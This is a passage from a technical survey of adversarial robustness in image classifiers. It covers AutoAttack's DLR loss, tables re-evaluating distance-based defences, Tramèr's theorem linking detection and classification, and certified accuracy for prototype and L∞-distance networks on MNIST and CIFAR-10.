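−(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 0 for the correct class and −180 and −200 for the two strongest wrong ones. The cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, but the DLR loss is −180/200, or −0.9. Dividing all the logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss at −0.9, whereas the cross-entropy of these three classes rises to 0.26. The scale of the network's outputs therefore cannot hide the DLR loss in the way that it hid cross-entropy. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries nine wrong classes.

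Croce and Hein ran the package on several of the defences described earlier. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. "Claimed" is the accuracy under attack that they took from each defence's original paper.

| Defence | Clean | Claimed | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
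| Radial blocks, MNIST | 98.9 | 64.3 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prototype conformity, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 32.3 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 33.9 | 0.3 |
| MMC, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| MMC with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80.9 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 43.5 | 49.7 | 43.5 |
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 44.0 |

The prototype conformity loss of Mustafa and colleagues gave almost no protection. Even the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 8.2%, so the network's gradients were still informative. The original 10-step PGD attack was probably too weak.

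On the MMC network, by contrast, the cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy only from 93.5% to 89.5%, while the targeted DLR attack, with the same number of steps per target, lowered it to zero. The claimed 31.4% matches the original result for the 110-layer version, so the extra depth that seemed to improve robustness did not help against a better attack. The comparison also suggests that the 24% Tramèr and colleagues started from was not a pure cross-entropy result. It is much closer to what Pang and colleagues measured with an attack that followed the distances.

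Square Attack left 33.9% accuracy on the prototype conformity network and 35.8% on the MMC network, both slightly above the claimed figures. An evaluator who used only this attack to check for gradient masking might have concluded that the claims were sound. A black-box attack can reveal masking when it succeeds, but it may fail only because it needs more queries.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to zero against the radial blocks of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, while the cross-entropy attack left 30.5%. They had ruled out gradient masking, but the blocks had made the gradients misleading without removing the adversarial examples.

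### How much the attack loss matters on other networks

The choice of loss also affects measurements on networks that do resist attack, though by much less. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) compared losses on adversarially trained networks using AutoAttack's version of PGD. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of these networks at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

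| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 70 layers | 73.5 | 71.6 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 70 layers | 48.1 | 43.9 | 42.9 | 42.7 |
| SVHN, 28 layers | 68.3 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 28 layers | 37.4 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 31.3 |

Cross-entropy gives a strong gradient at the start, but DLR is better at closing the remaining gap between the correct class and the nearest wrong class. The hybrid in the fourth column uses cross-entropy for the first few steps to find a promising direction, then switches to DLR. On the CIFAR-10 network, it found almost as many adversarial examples as the targeted attack, in 1,372 seconds instead of 9,897. Using the two losses in the opposite order left the network with 72.9% accuracy.

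Attacking with cross-entropy alone overstated accuracy by 2.8 to 6.2 percentage points across the four networks. Under L2 budgets, the difference was less than one point for the two networks used to compare these losses. A designer who reports that a new output layer adds two points under an L∞ attack therefore has to show that the layer has not just made one loss less effective.

### Rejecting altered images is almost as hard as classifying them

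Lee and colleagues also used their Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) worked out what this detector's published results would imply if they held against every attack within the budget, but he did not attack the detector directly.

Tramèr's theorem applies to any detector and any distance between inputs. A detector counts as robust on an image x at budget ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε of x. A detector that rejects everything is not robust, because it doesn't classify x correctly. Tramèr uses a detector that is robust at ε to construct a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2.

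The classifier runs the detector on the input x̂, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector assigns x̂ a class, the classifier outputs that class. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the class the detector assigns to that input.

Suppose the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2, from x to x̂. The search must find an accepted input, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x̂. If the search finds a different accepted input x′ first, x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector is robust at ε, it must give x′ the correct class.

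The argument is the same as for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The same factor of two limited the rejection threshold in the earlier two-centre example. The theorem, however, covers every detector and measures the attacker's change to the input rather than to the features.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. This also rejects every clean image on which the classifier is not robust, so the detector's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

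Neither construction is practical, because searching every input near an image is intractable for a deep network. One could object that a good detector might exist without making a good classifier easier to build. Tramèr replies that computing power does not seem to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarially trained models can already classify all the altered CIFAR-10 training images correctly but do much worse on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. The construction uses the trained detector unchanged and needs no more data. He acknowledges that this evidence is not proof.

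### What the published detectors would imply

Tramèr used the theorem to check fourteen published detectors. When a paper did not report robust accuracy directly, he estimated it by subtracting the rate of false alarms, the rate of missed attacks and the error rate on clean images from 100%. This tends to underestimate the claimed robust accuracy, because an image can count towards more than one rate.

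For Lee and colleagues, the calculation gives at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 20/255. By the theorem, this would imply an inefficient classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255. The best classifier that Tramèr could find had 59% accuracy at that budget. The implied 81% is also higher than the 76.4% that Wang reported in 2026 for a distance head on a strong adversarially trained network, at a smaller budget of 8/255.

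Tramèr's calculation shows that the Mahalanobis detector's published detection rates are very unlikely to hold under an adaptive attack. It doesn't show how accurate the detector would be under one, because he had to treat a result measured on a few fixed attacks as an approximation of the worst case over all possible attacks.

Twelve of the fourteen detectors implied classifiers better than the best known at the time. In most cases, the designers had tested only fixed attacks, but an adaptive attack can also be too weak. One MNIST detector appeared to keep at least 74% accuracy against adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could often replace the image with a real example of a different digit.

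Passing the check doesn't make a detector robust either. Roth and co-authors' 2019 detector, one of the two that passed, implied 66% accuracy at a budget where the best classifier reached 79%. But Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented it when they re-evaluated thirteen defences.

The theorem leaves room for rejection to be useful. A system that can reject inputs may be as accurate against perturbations of 8/255 as a classifier is at 4/255, so a threshold could raise robust accuracy without a breakthrough in classification. Methods with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector guaranteed 37% at 8/255. But the comparison involved no distance threshold, and adding one to a network that is not already robust does not provide the same benefit.

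### What the distance layer adds to adversarial training

Of the distance-based defences that Croce and Hein tested, only the MMC network with adversarial training kept substantial accuracy under attack. It kept 43.5%, compared with 44.0% for the standard adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy was about six points lower. The cross-entropy attack alone left the MMC network with 57.1%, which would have made it look clearly better than the standard network.

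The robustness a network gains from adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used to generate the training examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the defences they studied, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defence makes adversarial examples hard to find during training, the network learns to resist a weak attack and remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

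Other changes have improved accuracy under attack much more than changes to the output layer have. One network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020, trained with additional images, kept 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 70-layer network in the 2026 comparison kept 70.7% at the same budget. Its developers used adversarial training with extra images generated by a diffusion model, and an ordinary output layer. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such networks mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and the strongest published network to which Wang added a distance head started from 74.1%.

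Wang's output head raised that figure by 2.3 points, less than the difference between attack losses on each of the four networks in the table above. But Wang tested several attacks, so the gain does not depend on cross-entropy alone.

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also combines a geometric constraint with adversarial training. Hypersphere embedding scales both the feature vector and the class weight vectors to a fixed length. If that length is 1 and the angle between two vectors is θ, their squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, so choosing the smallest angle is the same as choosing the nearest centre. Pang, Yang and colleagues report consistent improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet across several forms of adversarial training. Adversarial training still provides most of the robustness, so the constraint has a smaller role than the MMC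 loss had on its own.

Measuring what the distance layer contributes requires two networks with the same architecture, images and adversarial training that differ only in their output layer and loss. Each must then be attacked with methods suited to it. Pang and colleagues trained such a pair in 2019. Under untargeted 50-step PGD, the MMC network kept 55.0% accuracy and the softmax network 53.9%. AutoAttack later reduced the MMC figure by 11.5 points, but Croce and Hein's comparison does not include the matching softmax network. If the softmax network had lost only 3 points, as the standard adversarially trained network did, its accuracy under attack would have been about 7 points higher than the MMC network's.

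## Can distance units give provable robustness?

An attack gives only an upper limit on a network's accuracy under perturbation. When a network keeps 43.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a better attack may still lower that figure. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. It counts only the test inputs for which a proof shows that the network's answer stays correct under every perturbation within the budget, so no future attack within that budget can push accuracy below it. Distance rules are well suited to such proofs because of the triangle inequality.

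### The margin certificate

Suppose an input lies at distance d⁺ from the nearest prototype of its own class and at distance d⁻ from the nearest prototype of any other class. The margin is m = d⁻ − d⁺. If an attacker moves the input by r, the triangle inequality implies that its distance to any fixed point changes by at most r. The nearest prototype of its own class is then at most d⁺ + r away, and every prototype of another class is at least d⁻ − r away. The prediction stays correct as long as d⁺ + r < d⁻ − r, which means r < m/2.

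For example, if two prototypes are 10 apart and an image lies between them, 1 away from the right one, the margin is 9 − 1 = 8 and the certified radius is 4. The midpoint is exactly 4 away, so no larger radius would be valid. The proof needs plain distances, because squared distances would give a gap of 80 here, and half of that is not a valid radius.

Saralajew and co-authors used this certificate in 2020 for learning vector quantisation (LVQ), an older method that trains one or more prototypes per class and picks the class of the nearest one. Their proof covered distances that come from a norm or something close to it. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, showed that the certificate holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The attacker's budget must be measured with the same distance the classifier uses.

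The certificate is often far too cautious. Put the right prototype at (0, 0), the wrong one at (10, 0) and the image at (1, 20). The distances are 20.02 and 21.93, so the certified radius is only 0.95. But the boundary between the prototypes is the vertical line halfway between them, and the image is 4 away from it. For Euclidean distance, the exact distance to the boundary between two prototypes w⁺ and w⁻ is

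(‖x − w⁻‖² − ‖x − w⁺‖²) / (2‖w⁺ − w⁻‖).

This equals m/2 times the ratio (d⁻ + d⁺)/‖w⁺ − w⁻‖, which is never below 1. The ratio is large when an image is much farther from both prototypes than they are from each other, which is common for images with hundreds of pixels.

Voráček and Hein measured the difference on MNIST, using a classifier with 4,000 Euclidean prototypes. The simple certificate gave an average L2 radius of 0.39, and bounds based on the boundary formula gave 1.86. Restricting the attacker to pixel values between 0 and 1 raised the average to 1.96, close to the exact value of 1.99. The exact calculation took about half a second per image.

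### Certified prototypes on handwritten digits

Better proofs changed the reported robustness of classifiers that were already trained. Saralajew and co-authors had certified 34.4% accuracy for their Euclidean LVQ model on MNIST at an L2 budget of 1.58. The exact calculation gave 67.1% for the same model.

Voráček and Hein also used their faster bounds for training. Their loss adds up the certified radii of the training images, with negative values for misclassified ones. A cap on each radius stops a few easy images from dominating the sum. Training took a few hours on a laptop. The table gives percentage certified accuracy on MNIST at three L2 budgets.

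| Classifier | Clean | 1.5 | 1.58 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes trained on the bounds | 97.3 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
| LVQ model of Saralajew and co-authors | 95.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| Nearest training image | 96.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| Best neural network with a deterministic proof | 97.0 | not reported | 62.8 | not reported |
| Randomised smoothing, less noise | 98.7 | 81.8 | not reported | 0 |
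| Randomised smoothing, more noise | 93.7 | 62.7 | not reported | 44.9 |

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer, with a guarantee that holds with high probability. Its lower-noise version beat the prototypes at a perturbation budget of 1.5 but gave no guarantees at 2.

An L2 guarantee is weak against L∞ attacks, which can change every pixel. On a 784-pixel digit, an L2 radius of 1.58 covers L∞ changes only up to 1.58/√784, or 0.056. Calculating the L∞ distance to the decision boundaries directly gives a better guarantee, and the Euclidean prototypes had a certified accuracy of 85.8% for L∞ changes up to 0.1.

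Prototypes that use L∞ distance had a provable accuracy of at least 91.2% at that budget and 78.7% at 0.3. Computing their exact robustness is intractable in general, but the lower bound at 0.3 is almost exact, because AutoAttack reduced accuracy there to 78.9%. Neural networks with L∞ guarantees did better, reaching about 93% at 0.3.

The larger limitation is that pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. On CIFAR-10, an LVQ model with 1,280 prototypes classified only 48.6% of unaltered images correctly.

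### What a feature extractor does to the radius

A feature extractor can make photographs easier to classify, but the certificate then applies to changes in the features, while the attacker changes pixels. Converting it into a guarantee about pixels requires the extractor's Lipschitz constant L, the most the features can move per unit of change in the input. A pixel change of length r moves the features by at most Lr, so the prediction is safe if Lr < m/2. The certified radius in pixel space is therefore m/(2L).

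With a margin of 4 and L = 50, the certified radius is 0.04. If no upper bound on L is known, the certified radius is zero, however far apart the centres are.

The broken MMC network illustrates how large L can be. Features that start on the correct centre have to move almost 7.5 to change the prediction, but Pang and colleagues needed an average L2 change of only 0.17 in the image. If the features started on the centre, the extractor moved them about 44 times as far as the attacker moved the image.

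Voráček and Hein directly tested a certified classifier in feature space. They compared CIFAR-10 photographs using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the normalised features of a fixed AlexNet network. LPIPS distance is a Euclidean distance between feature vectors, so the prototype proofs apply. Clean accuracy rose to 80.3%, and certified accuracy was 40.5% at the LPIPS budget they tested. Against L∞ changes to the pixels, measured accuracy was 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. These results are compatible with the certificate because a tiny change to the pixels can be a large change in LPIPS distance.

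Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tried to keep L small during training. They state the same rule for any classifier on top of an extractor: if the classifier tolerates feature changes up to ε and the extractor has Lipschitz constant L near the input, the combination tolerates input changes up to ε/L. For each training image x they draw a noisy neighbour y and add the penalty

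max(0, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²),

which is positive only when the features move too far. This costs much less than adversarial training, because it requires no search for the worst neighbour.

Shrinking all the features reduces L and the margin by the same factor, so a smaller L does not by itself give a larger radius. The penalty helps only if training reduces the response to noise by a larger factor than it reduces the distances between classes.

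On MNIST, the penalised extractor with one prototype per class had 98.1% clean accuracy and kept about 53% under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.2, where all the unpenalised networks were near zero. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.5%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed the same average L2 change, 0.194, with and without the penalty. Khan and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

The paper does not claim certified accuracy, because the trained feature extractors exceeded the target stretch limit of L = 0.032 for 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The average stretch was 0.028 on MNIST, below the limit, and 0.081 on CIFAR-10.

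Even an average below the target is weak evidence of robustness to attacks, because random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction. The MNIST extractor maps 784 pixels to 16 features. For a linear map of that shape, the largest stretch is at least √(784/16) = 7 times the average stretch in a random direction. If the extractor is close to linear around each image, an average of 0.028 implies an L of at least 0.2, about six times the target.

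Khan and colleagues also report a mistake from their early experiments. They had included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to increase, which made the network look much more robust than it was. The network does not use the penalty to make predictions, so including it diverted the attack from changing them.

### Intervals through every layer

A designer can build the whole network from units whose response to a perturbation is easy to calculate, instead of controlling an ordinary extractor. Agrawal and colleagues did this with MWD units, formerly called RBFI units. They used interval propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer.

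In the earlier RBFI example, the unit has centre (0, 1) and scaling factors 3 and 1, and it outputs 0.70 for the input (0.2, 0.9). If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, the first lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the second between 0.8 and 1.

Each Gaussian term exp(−(u_i(x_i − w_i))²) depends on only one input, so its range can be computed from that input's interval. The first term ranges from 0.44 to 0.91 and the second from 0.96 to 1. The unit outputs the smallest of its terms, so its output ranges from 0.44 to 0.91. The paper's printed formula takes the largest term, but this is probably a misprint, because an input with a scaling factor near zero would then keep the unit's output close to 1 for every image.

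The next layer uses these output ranges as its input intervals. After the last layer, an image is certified if the lowest possible output for the correct class is above the highest possible output for every other class. The calculation takes perhaps two or three times as long as an ordinary prediction.

The ranges from interval propagation are exact for one unit but too wide for a whole network. Two units in the first layer may depend on the same pixel, so one can reach its maximum only when the other is low. Interval propagation treats their ranges as independent, so the ranges for later layers include cases where both are at their maximum.

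MWD units limit how wide the ranges can get, because no unit's output range can be wider than 1. At ε = 0.1, an ordinary unit with 784 weights of size 0.05 has a range 7.8 wide before its activation function. The calculation also uses the position of the particular image, unlike the earlier sensitivity bound for RBFI networks.

On MNIST with ε = 0.2, Agrawal and colleagues report a certified accuracy above 83% in their abstract and "over 80%" in the text. Simple attacks with the same ε reduced a normally trained ReLU network's accuracy to below 5%. Certified accuracy stays close to the accuracy measured under attack up to ε = 0.2, then falls towards zero.

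For budgets between 0.05 and 0.25, the MWD network's certified accuracy was also higher than the accuracy under attack of the paper's adversarially trained ReLU networks. But those networks were weak baselines because they were trained on examples from weak attacks.

Ordinary units can also do well under interval propagation if training takes the intervals into account. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the ranges during training and minimises the loss for the worst outputs they allow. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) lists, for comparison, an IBP-trained ReLU network with 91.8% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. That is higher than the MWD guarantee at a larger budget. Agrawal and colleagues trained their network on unaltered digits with no robustness term, so the two results differ in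 training as well as in units.

### A unit that cannot amplify a perturbation

Zhang, Cai and colleagues removed the Gaussian and the scaling factors. Their unit outputs

‖x − w‖_∞ + b,

the largest difference between any input and its stored value, plus a bias. If no input changes by more than ε, this largest difference cannot change by more than ε either, so the unit has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

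The output of every unit in the first layer therefore changes by at most ε. These outputs are the inputs to the second layer, so the second layer's outputs also change by at most ε, and the same holds for every later layer. The whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L∞ norm, whatever its depth, width and trained weights.

The final layer scores each class by its negative distance. A perturbation of size ε can lower the correct class's score by up to ε and raise a wrong class's score by up to ε. The prediction is therefore certified if the correct class leads by more than 2ε, which is the same condition as in the margin certificate. At a budget of 8/255, the lead must exceed 16/255, or about 0.063. Checking this takes one forward pass through the network.

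The argument fails for Euclidean distance. A single Euclidean unit's output also changes by at most the length of the input change. But if the outputs of all 5,120 units in a layer change by 1, the layer's output vector moves a Euclidean distance of √5120, or about 72, and the next layer receives this larger change.

The output of an L∞-distance unit keeps growing as the input moves away from the stored point, so the unit is not local, unlike a Gaussian. Its guarantee comes from the limit on its slope, not from the fading response that Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind.

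A dot-product unit can have the same limit if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. Networks of such units are hard to make both accurate and robust, and with ordinary activation functions they cannot represent some simple functions whose Lipschitz constant is 1. GroupSort, which adds sorting to overcome this, had 97.0% clean accuracy on MNIST but only 2.0% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. The first L∞-distance network had 92.6% certified accuracy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues suspect that GroupSort is hard to optimise because of the constraint on its weights, which training has to enforce with a slow correction step.

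They also proved that L∞-distance networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region, using layers only two units wider than the input. The proof places a pyramid at each point of a fine grid, with its peak at the function's value there and sides that fall at slope 1. At any point in the region, the height of the highest pyramid is then close to the function's value.

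Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) give a second construction, for classification, in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*. Their two-layer network has one hidden unit per training image, which measures the input's distance to that image. The output unit for each class stores a large number C for hidden units whose images belong to the class and 0 for the others. It then computes the largest absolute difference between these stored numbers and the hidden units' distances. If C is large enough, this equals C minus the distance to the nearest training image of the class. Subtracting C leaves the negative of that distance, so the network picks the class of the nearest training image.

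This network certifies every training image if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. CIFAR-10's classes are far enough apart for a budget ε of 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. But the construction only memorises the training images, and nearest-neighbour rules on pixels do badly on new photographs. The construction proves that the architecture does not rule out robust classification, but not that training will find a network that generalises.

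### Training with a growing exponent

Only the input with the largest difference gets a gradient, as in an RBFI unit. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained their network directly, less than 1% of the parameters changed during a whole pass through the data. Trained this way, the network reached 28.2% clean accuracy and 7.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Instead of using pseudogradients as de Alfaro did, Zhang, Cai and colleagues replace the unit itself during training with the L_p distance,

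(Σ_i |x_i − w_i|^p)^(1/p),

which approaches the L∞ distance as p grows. The gradient for each input is proportional to its difference raised to the power p − 1. With p = 8, an input whose difference is 90% of the largest receives 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the largest gradient. With p = 1000, it receives about 10⁻⁴⁶ of it.

Training starts with the Lp distance at p = 8, so that many weights learn at once, then gradually raises p to 1000 and finishes with the true L∞ distance. This change alone raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 55.6% and certified accuracy to 32.6%.

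Other common training tools needed changes too. Batch normalisation normally shifts and rescales each layer's outputs, but the network used only the shift because rescaling would change the Lipschitz constant. Each hidden layer started close to a copy of its input, which helps deeper networks train. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks weights according to their Euclidean length, lowered certified accuracy, while a version based on the L_p norm raised it slightly. With all of these changes, the network reached 33.3% certified accuracy. Adding a small ordinary network on top and certifying it with intervals raised this to 35.4% but cut clean accuracy from 56.8% to 50.8%.

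Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that increasing the exponent p during training had caused a new problem. With finite p, a layer with n inputs can amplify an L∞ change by a factor of n^(1/p). For 5,120 inputs and p = 8, this factor is 2.9, and the factors for the six layers of the CIFAR-10 network multiply to 568. At p = 1000, the total is only about 1.05. Early in training, when p is small, one class may therefore lead the others by 0.063 even though the image is very close to the class boundary.

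The original loss was a hinge loss, which is zero once the correct class leads by a threshold θ and otherwise grows with the shortfall. The developers had set θ to 80/255, five times what the budget requires, to compensate for the large early leads. The leads shrank sharply as p rose, and at the end only 1.6% of training images exceeded the threshold. Because almost every image was below it, the loss maximised the average lead, giving as much weight to images that could never be certified as to those just short of certification.

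The revised loss is

λ · CE(s · g(x)) + min(1, hinge(g(x)/θ)),

where g(x) is the vector of class scores, CE is cross-entropy and s is a trainable scale. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the classes apart even when the Lipschitz constant is large, so it dominates while p is small. Its weight λ falls almost to zero as p grows. The hinge term is capped at 1, the value it has for a tie, so misclassified images stop affecting it and training concentrates on images that are already correct.

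The table compares results, in per cent, for the same architecture. The last two columns give results for the ordinary network with the highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, excluding guarantees that hold only with high probability.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Original training, clean | Original training, certified | Revised loss, clean | Revised loss, certified | Best ordinary network, clean | Best ordinary network, certified |
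|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 93.2 | 97.7 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.3 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 78.4 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 33.3 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 48.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 55.1 | 19.3 | 48.5 | 29.0 | 36.7 | 24.5 |

At the two larger CIFAR-10 budgets, the distance network led by about five percentage points in certified accuracy and also had higher clean accuracy. At 2/255 it was clearly worse on both. The ordinary network that did better at 2/255 needed days on one graphics processor to certify its test images, while the distance network needed a single pass.

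SortNet, a later architecture from the same group, generalises the L∞-distance unit. It sorts the absolute differences between inputs and stored values, then takes a weighted sum of the sorted list, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest difference gives back the original unit. The guarantee still holds because if each difference changes by at most ε, each entry in the sorted list changes by at most ε, and so does the weighted sum. The unit can therefore respond to many inputs without amplifying a perturbation.

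### What the guarantee costs

On MNIST, a network can be certifiably robust with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The revised network classified 98.6% of clean digits correctly, the same as de Alfaro's ordinary fully connected ReLU network.

Certification reduces clean accuracy much more on photographs. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the certified network misclassified 46% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. In Croce and Hein's tests, standard adversarial training gave 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The certified network's clean accuracy was 33 points lower, but its accuracy under any attack within the budget was guaranteed to be at least 40.1%. The strongest adversarially trained networks of 2026 have over 70% accuracy under attack at the same budget, but without any proof.

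A better proof would not close this gap. PGD with 100 steps reduced the distance network's accuracy to 41.8%, less than two points above the certified figure, so fewer than 2% of the images can be robust but uncertified. The network misclassifies nearly all the uncertified images, either without an attack or under one.

Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from the architecture rather than the guarantee. These distance networks are fully connected and treat an image as a plain list of numbers, whereas the adversarially trained networks are convolutional. With the revised loss, clean accuracy also fell as the perturbation budget used in training grew, from 60.6% at 2/255 to 54.3% at 8/255 and 48.5% at 16/255.

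Larger datasets are harder still. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the 2021 network with a small ordinary network on top certified 16.3% of images at a budget of 1/255, with 21.8% clean accuracy. The previous best certified result was slightly lower, at 15.9%. It came from an ordinary network that had a higher clean accuracy, 27.9%, but needed 33 times as much computation.
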